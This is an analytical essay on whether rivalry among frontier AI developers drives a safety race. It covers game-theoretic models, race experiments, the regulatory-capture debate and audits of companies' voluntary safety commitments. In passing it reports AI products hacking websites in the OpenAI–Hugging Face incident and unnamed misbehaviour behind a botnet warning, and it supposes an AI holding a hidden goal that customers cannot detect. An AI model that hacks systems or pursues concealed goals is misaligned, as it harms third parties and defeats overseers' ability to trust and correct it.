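Commentators usually describe the AI industry as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Martin also uses the term in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, but he writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down "without some assurance that the other would not take advantage". If assurance would be enough, they are in an assurance game. No developer has stopped by itself, but this is little evidence of which game they are in, because slowing alone has the worst payoff in both.

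Public statements can do more to slow the race if it is an assurance game than if it is a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In an assurance game, this could lead companies to slow down by making each more confident that the others will too, but it would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by racing whatever the others do.

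Companies normally find it easier to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, because one that cheats can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could remove this protection by making the competition more like a single round. Superintelligence would be the extreme case, because the first company to build it might never again have to compete with its rivals on equal terms.

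### Newer models and experiments

Economists have recently built models in which developers can respond to one another over time. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, the only stable outcome is pacing, in which the leader pauses until safety work or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can be stable, much as in the assurance game.

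So purely selfish firms might slow down without a regulator if the danger is great enough and they recognize it. Firms that mistook a high risk for a low one would race when better-informed firms would not.

The two-firm model also reverses the older finding about information. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break a truce. Because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, they can use information to judge how hard they must race but not to catch a rival that cheats. Real developers make decisions repeatedly and use models internally before releasing them, so the case for openness looks stronger than the 2013 paper suggests.

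*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a shared limit might help. In its model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the computing power they may devote to research extends this period to 69 months and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down less than they would under the common limit, so only part of the benefit is achieved.

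Gan separates two reasons laboratories race. Each wants the prize for arriving first, and each ignores the harm its speed does to the others. The prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and coordinating if the risk from racing is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. These figures are averages over the two orders in which the reasons can be removed.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not evidence that laboratories behave this way. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed.

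*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them and each would prefer that nobody built it.

People playing a simplified race show some of the same behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but increased their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. A player who always chose unsafe moves would face a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The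 game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

The experimenters predicted more caution at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, a rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe next. Players also tended to take more risks when behind, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Since the rules fixed the risk for each group, different theories of AI danger cannot explain the pattern. However, the penalty fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hit the cautious company.

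*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same game with seven language models and extended it to as many as five players. The models had no common strategy, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the state of play, so these results are poor evidence about how companies would behave.

### One mistaken developer is enough

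Competition among developers who care only about the common good can still go wrong. Suppose five laboratories each have a system that is in fact too dangerous to run. Each examines its own evidence and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the system safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 41%. For *N* laboratories that each have a probability *p* of making the mistake:

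chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With ten laboratories it is 65%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and pay too much. The most optimistic member decides what happens, even if the group's average judgement is excellent.

The 41% figure holds only if the laboratories' errors are independent. Laboratories read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors probably overlap. If they always made the same errors, the chance that any of them would wrongly go ahead would fall to 10%, but all five would then go ahead together. The curse also works in reverse. If a slowdown needs all five to take part, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it unnecessary, the slowdown has the same 41% chance of failing.

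Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for cases where any one of several people could act alone and affect everyone. Under this principle, each person holds back more than their own judgement suggests. They can share their evidence first. If they still disagree, anyone who would be the only one in favour can consider that the others have most likely noticed a problem. In one of their examples, a person deciding alone should act whenever the expected benefit is above zero, while each of four people should act only if it is at least one standard deviation above zero. Commercial rivalry pushes the other way, because a developer that is the only one willing to release a system may treat its rivals' reluctance as a market opportunity instead of a warning.

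### Liability, reputation and customers

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not normally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives much the same explanation and adds insurance as another pressure.

Part of this already applies to AI. A business will not keep using an AI agent that invents figures or deletes records in its accounts, so the developer that fixes those faults wins the contract. Much of today's alignment work improves the product in this way. A public failure can also damage a developer's reputation and bring lawsuits or new regulation.

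These incentives work best for ordinary failures and weaken as the potential disaster grows, so they are weakest for superintelligence. Customers notice when an AI makes up a figure, but they are unlikely to detect a hidden goal that affects its behaviour once in a million tasks. Many victims of a disaster would not be customers. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay, so a company with $1 trillion to lose has the same legal incentive to prevent a $20 trillion disaster as a $1 trillion one. After human extinction, there would be no one left to sue. Askell and colleagues add that a sudden leap in capability could come too quickly for courts or customers to respond.

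One way to strengthen them would be to make rivals share the cost of accidents. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, suggests that developers jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another. Each would then have a financial reason to inspect the others before anything went wrong, at least if the reckless developers joined.

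### What the position predicts

If competition distorts belief, we would expect developers' estimates of the danger to follow their commercial interests. We would also expect developers to judge incidents at other companies more harshly than similar ones at their own, and people who leave to become more worried than equally well-informed colleagues who stay. The claim would be doubtful if the companies' private assessments matched those of outsiders with the same evidence.

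If competition mainly blocks action, we would expect developers to sound as worried as outsiders but keep going anyway. We would also expect a company's safety effort to shrink with its lead, with shorter tests and weaker promises when a rival catches up. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the kind of event we would expect. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, complains that executives who signed a warning about extinction in 2023 have since sped up. That fits too, but it would fit equally well if they had never meant the warning.

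The two games predict different behavior once developers can reliably check one another's pace. In an assurance game, developers should slow down when they see that their rivals have done so. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would keep racing unless penalties were large enough to change the payoffs. If a developer with a narrow lead held back a valuable model for many months while its rivals kept racing, that would be evidence against both games.

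## The case that the shared alarm is self-interested or mistaken

Some critics reject the assumption, shared by both positions so far, that the developers fear something real. They think the companies agree because they share a commercial interest, or because the people who build AI have made the same mistake about it. If these critics are right, the developers' agreement is a poor reason to slow down, and governments should hesitate before helping them coordinate.

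### The charge of regulatory capture

On the night of 12 September 2026, hours after the heads of four rival companies had endorsed a slower pace, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote in a post quoted by Berkowitz, people would know the call for a slower pace was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Within days he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had pushed AI up the political agenda, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

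Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, set out a fuller version the next day in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He objects to a few dominant companies setting the safety rules and the pace of progress while asking for relief from competition law, and calls this "a cartel by any other name". He accepts that AI is dangerous, and warns that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. The need for guardrails, he writes, "is not the dispute and never has been". He was more dismissive of the risk of extinction three years earlier, as the headline of Mollman's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd...’* (2023) shows.

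Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, and never published criteria for others to qualify. The companies selling the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three such firms, by his account, and they went on to give top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. In 1985 European carmakers lobbied for an exemption from competition law, arguing that cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them. The car case is closer to his charge against the AI developers, since the ratings case mainly illustrates the risk of evaluators depending on the companies they grade.

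Costly rules can protect large companies because much of the cost is the same for companies of any size. Suppose new testing rules cost every developer $50 million a year. For Tarn, a developer with sales of $20 billion, that is 0.25% of revenue. For a start-up with sales of $100 million, it is half, and the start-up would probably give up. If such start-ups would have taken 1% of Tarn's sales, the rules save Tarn $200 million and leave it $150 million better off, even though it seems to have accepted a burden. Exempting small developers would remove most of that gain.

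*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay published by the research group fast.ai in 2023, raised this worry before the 2026 statements. It argued that nobody can be sure a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so rules that demand such assurance would push developers to keep their models to themselves and sell limited access. This would leave the dominance of a few companies "enshrined". Open-weights models, which anyone can download and run without supervision, are most at risk from such rules. Anthropic replied in 2026 that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Simon Willison's Weblog recorded. That does not fully answer the objection, because a safety standard that no downloadable model could meet would have the same effect as a ban.

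The developers' requests on competition law are narrower than the word "cartel" implies. Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Amodei asked the government to mediate or to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let laboratories share information about threats, and its sponsors say the ban on price-fixing would remain. But Mills also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a standards body, and that critics fear it will shut out smaller and open-source developers.

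Those who call the alarm self-interested have interests of their own. Sacks is a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a campaign group's attack on him. Cohere is one of the few prominent companies building large models outside the United States and China, as Fortune (2026) noted, so it stands to gain when governments distrust the American laboratories. Some people who fear regulatory capture also want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

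A company could also have selfish reasons to slow down other than shutting out rivals. Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, at a time when Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may be a poor sales pitch, in which case slowing down might be good business.

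### Why sincerity might not matter

Dave Karpf, who writes a newsletter on the history of the digital future, thinks Amodei means what he says but should not be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that good intentions give way to business needs. He says Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

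Karpf's most concrete argument concerns the pay of evaluators embedded at Anthropic, which advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to work for Anthropic. If the evaluator earns a similar salary, the money will probably come from funders who are themselves invested in the company. Supervisors inside banks can do their job because a government sent them and can impose severe fines. Without that backing, Karpf expects something closer to the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

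Solving the pay problem would require a government. A regulator could collect a levy from every developer, hire the evaluators at competitive salaries and assign them to companies, so that no company chose or paid its own.

Karpf would rely on penalties. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that companies would slow themselves down if they were liable when their products hacked websites and the government strictly enforced that liability. This is plausible for an episode like the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, which had an identifiable victim and limited damage. The argument is weaker for a disaster whose damages would exceed what a company could pay.

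By November, Amodei was asking for laws on several of these points. The five principles in his second essay on pacing cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He and Karpf still disagree about who should write the rules and how severe the penalties for breaking them should be. Karpf complains that Anthropic usually wants the government to make everyone adopt the practices Anthropic already follows.

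In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Ben Goertzel, a veteran researcher on human-level AI, analyses the plan partly as "civilized self-deception", something between honesty and fraud. The motivated reasoning described earlier makes a danger look smaller than it is, but a person who is fully alarmed can also deceive themselves by favouring a remedy that is unlikely ever to require much sacrifice from them.

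### Honest but wrong

Developers could also be sincere but mistaken. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the transformation will happen only as fast as people and organizations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, making discovery instantaneous only cuts the total from twelve years to eight.

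They contrast this with technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles. They write that many AI chief executives hold this view, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics. That makes the developers' agreement weaker evidence of danger, because people who start from the same assumption tend to reach the same conclusion, and each additional person who agrees may add little. Two of the three had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compared AI with electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species.

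Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want alignment to be one defence among many and give priority to resilience. That could mean ensuring that hospitals can restore their computers quickly after an attack. But the bottleneck argument is more convincing for benefits than for harms, because a botnet can spread without the regulatory approval that a new drug needs.

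They also doubt that recursive self-improvement is as close as many forecasts imply. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work, and most tests of self-improvement use the first kind. In the first results from CRUX, their programme of open-ended tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents had written.

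The writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion from figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares what the companies observed internally with forecasts of this horizon, including one from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

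| Forecast horizon at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR's measure, extrapolated for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| METR's measure, extrapolated for the best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

Dividing the 26.7-hour horizon in the last row by the two multiples gives an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He thinks benchmarks mislead because they favour tasks that a computer can mark and leave out the messier parts of real work.

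Even if AI agents reach 80% success only on short tasks, they could still make rapid progress where results are easy to check. Suppose an agent solves a long problem only 30% of the time. If ten copies try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%, and a checker can discard the failures. This applies to mathematics and to hacking, where it is clear whether a break-in has succeeded. The agents' unreliability is therefore less reassuring about cyberattacks than about research that needs judgement.

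Naam's figures are also weak evidence about Anthropic, which has released less data. METR studied the company's internal data and found that its models were speeding up AI progress, but Naam writes that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, which he calls irresponsible. If his figures are typical, Amodei's warning of a catastrophic botnet within six to twelve months looks too early, though the misbehaviour that prompted it did happen.

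### Testing the capture charge

If developers gain from their alarm about superintelligence, that alarm is weaker evidence of danger, but it could still be justified. The table compares a sincerely worried company with one that only wants rules in its favour.

| | Sincere company | Company seeking capture | Can outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | Gives up some sales or time alone | Waits until rivals must pay too | Partly, since release dates are public but postponed training runs are not |
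| Inspection | Gives up control over evaluators and their reports | Picks the evaluators and edits what they publish | Only if the contracts and redactions are public |
| Private views | As worried as in public | Much less worried than in public | Rarely, through leaks, lawsuits and former staff |
| Rules | Backs limits that cost the largest developers most | Backs fixed costs that small rivals can't afford | Yes, from bills, testimony and lobbying |

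Sacks's dare concerns the first row. Slowing down alone would be much stronger evidence that a company is sincere than failing to slow would be that it isn't. Suppose a sincere company has a 20% chance of slowing down alone, because it fears that rivals will overtake it, and an insincere one has a 2% chance. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a company is sincere should rise to 91% if it slows, but only drop to 45% if it doesn't. rahulxyz makes a similar leap in concluding that people should ignore whatever the laboratories say about risk because they released stronger models after endorsing a slower pace.

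Individual sacrifices are also hard to interpret. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, and Altman postponed its share sale, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. Anthropic went ahead with its sale. OpenAI therefore does better than Anthropic on Karpf's test, even though Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and does not believe Altman is. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

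Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders the same access. A company seeking regulatory capture could also do this, as long as it kept control of the evaluators. Such a company would want the kind of control seen in the redactions in METR's report. But a company would also make such redactions to keep trade secrets from competitors, and only someone who has seen the missing passages can say which explanation is right.

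What little outsiders know of developers' private views counts against capture. Goertzel recounts that a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit, saying that people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sacks thinks the resignation was staged, and anyone who agrees will discount this evidence. But the academics in the survey that Alexander cited are worried too, and some outsiders want to go much further than the developers do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that AI research should pause as soon as possible and that making the risk very small will take many years. Capture is a poor explanation for fear among people with no model to sell, though it better explains the particular rules that companies ask for.

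Those rules are the easiest part of the test to observe. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips because nothing stronger felt possible. Transparency adds little work for a company that already publishes a lot, and export controls hold back Chinese competitors, so a sceptic can explain both as regulatory capture. The speed limit he now supports would restrict Anthropic's own research, and would probably affect the companies with the best models most.

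A speed limit on AI progress can also preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose one developer, Halden, has a model that scores 100 on some measure of capability, its rival Tarn has one that scores 80, and a law lets each improve by 10 points a year. After two years they score 120 and 100, and Tarn is still 20 points behind. If the law instead capped scores at 110, Tarn could catch up in three years at the same pace. Amodei wrote in his first essay on pacing that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a leader seeking regulatory capture would want the same thing. A leading developer that supported a cap, along with exemptions for small companies, would be much harder to accuse of seeking capture.

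## Whether developers kept the safety promises they made

If rivalry pushes developers to cut corners on safety, they should break their voluntary promises early, because there is no fine for doing so. Frontier developers have made many such promises to governments since 2023, and several groups have checked whether they kept them. The leading developers did much of what they had promised, though sometimes late. The hardest promises to check are the expensive ones, such as protecting a model from theft or refusing to build one that is too dangerous.

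### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Cohere and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight promises, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out as follows:

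- Test models, with outside help, for dangers such as assistance with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
- Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
- Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Reward outsiders who report flaws.
- Help people recognize AI-generated audio and images.
- Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks.
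- Do research on risks to society.
- Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the wording is too loose to test. The seventh promise includes the line "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company with such a team could claim to have done. The July version also covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so the promises arguably didn't apply to a new model slightly weaker than a rival's existing one. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

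Safety frameworks were more specific. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted frameworks before the Seoul summit of May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the three. Their if-then commitments require a company to guard a model's weights more tightly and limit what users can do with it if the model gets close to a dangerous capability. If those safeguards aren't good enough, the company must stop deployment or development. On outside oversight, the three companies said only that they intended to explore it.

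Sixteen companies, including all five main frontier developers, then made a similar promise to governments. In the UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to publish a framework for severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each company had to state in its framework what level of risk would be intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that level. The companies promised, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing their models.

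This promise is strong as written, but each company set its own thresholds, so it could decide how strict the promise was. The companies could also change their approach later if they publicly gave reasons.

There was already some reason to doubt the developers' promises when they signed. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had agreed to let the UK's AI safety institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the agreed access.

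### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had not signed.

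The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. So the companies competing hardest to build the most powerful models appear to have kept more of their promises than companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the race-to-the-bottom argument, in which the fiercest competitors should have the worst records. But some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't train their own models, so the comparison favors the frontier developers.

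Scores varied widely between promises. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half the companies got full marks automatically because they made no models that generate either. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes work out at 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a confidential arrangement for sharing information with the government.

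A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. A company might keep quiet about excellent security to avoid helping thieves, or keep quiet because its security is poor. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof.

The scoring was generous in other ways. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company also gets the point even if it would have done the same thing anyway, so the scores don't measure what the promises changed. The 53% may therefore understate compliance while overstating what the White House achieved.

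### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise is easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, names ten of the original sixteen companies as publishers. Of the other six, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. Of the four companies that signed after the summit, Magic and Nvidia had frameworks and 01.AI and MiniMax did not.

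The Midas Project, a watchdog group, was stricter because it checked what the documents contained. Ten of the sixteen companies published a framework, but in a press release nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) judged that only six had fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta and xAI had both published something but were among those that fell short. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

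The companies that missed the deadline had little reason to hurry afterwards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no framework in late 2025. Two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI.

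All five main frontier developers did publish, so the worst failures were among companies further from the frontier. This may not be very reassuring if one of those companies catches up.

### Google's missing system card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and let anyone use it for free. It advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety testing. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that the omission broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit.

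Google explained that the release was "experimental". According to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google published a system card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, for essentially the same model, now labelled a preview. The six-page card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. It published a longer report in late June.

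In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But it told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it (*60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*).

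Google's delay in publishing a report on its new model is hard to call a breach of the Seoul text by itself, because the text sets no date for publishing one. Google also said it had tested the model internally before release, as the text requires. The stronger charge is that Google did not keep its promise to explain how governments take part in testing. In April a Fortune reporter asked Google whether the UK institute had been involved, and Google did not answer.

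The "experimental" label matters more for the future. If a company can release a model to the whole public and owe no safety report because it calls the release experimental, it can postpone the report whenever speed is valuable. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. A similar dispute arose in 2026 over an update to Gemini's Deep Think mode. Google said its tests of the earlier model still applied, and later added that it had run more tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* suggests, based on that release, that the Deep Think update had already been running on the new model.

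OpenAI also relied on a definition in 2025, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Its case was better than Google's, since OpenAI already had stronger models and the Seoul commitments cover only frontier systems. Competition probably made both companies more eager to release quickly, but neither gave competition as a reason.

### xAI's overdue framework

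xAI published its framework on the day of the Seoul deadline, but as a draft. The draft covered only "future models not currently in development", so it applied to nothing that xAI was selling or building at the time. xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months.

xAI's own three-month deadline for its full safety framework passed on 10 May 2025 with no new version and no explanation. The Midas Project noticed the lapse, according to *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025). In July xAI released Grok 4, also without a safety report, although Musk has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The full framework is dated 20 August (xAI, 2025), six months after the Seoul deadline and more than three months after xAI's own.

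xAI's failure is clearer than Google's because xAI chose the second deadline itself. It also shows that a leader's alarm about AI does not guarantee that his company will finish even a written safety framework on time. The finished framework set numerical thresholds for risk, but by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no procedure linking a breach of those thresholds to a release decision.

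### Grades for safety practice

Counting documents is a poor way to measure how safely a company works. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's latest index, published in July 2026. They used evidence on 37 indicators, and five of the companies also answered a survey. The experts graded against absolute standards and each decided which indicators mattered most, but they had no inside access to the companies.

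| Developer | White House indicators met by end of 2024 | Framework by the Seoul deadline | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes, but incomplete according to The Midas Project | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | Draft only | F |

The companies rank in a similar order in each column, which suggests that the differences between them are real. The grades themselves are less certain. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the panel included several people known for their concern about advanced AI, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A panel of experts less worried about advanced AI might have raised every grade and left the order much the same. Mistral, which got an F, objected that the method penalizes companies that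 publish their models' weights.

The index also lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own survey answer. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth, so an honest company could look worse than one that exaggerates.

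Transparency seems to be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) found that companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 for openness about their main models, down from 58 the year before. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The index covers topics such as training data, computing power and how people use a model after its release.

Part of the drop comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria (Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*), and it added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Adding those three companies can't explain the whole drop, because even if each had scored 15, about the average for the lowest group, the other ten would have averaged only 47.5. Stricter criteria, greater secrecy or both could explain the rest. The Index team prepared the reports for six of the thirteen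 companies, including Anthropic and xAI, because those six did not submit their own (Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025)).

All of these audits depend on what companies choose to publish, and this creates a perverse incentive to make vague promises. Suppose Halden promises to test every model for four weeks before release and does so for nine models out of ten, while Tarn promises to test "as appropriate" and tests two of ten. Halden has broken its promise once, but nobody can show that Tarn has broken its promise at all.

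Real frameworks contain a lot of language like Tarn's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit.

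Immature science can't fully explain the low scores, although nuclear power is a strict standard for such a young industry. A company that combined the best practices already in its rivals' frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median.

### How the frameworks spread

The same record also allows a more hopeful reading. Safety frameworks, in which companies say in advance when they would stop, spread quickly for a voluntary practice. One company had a framework in September 2023, three had one by the Seoul summit, and twelve did by early 2025.

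The contents also grew alike, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows in an updated comparison of the twelve.

| What the framework contains | Number of frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people use the model | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
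| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

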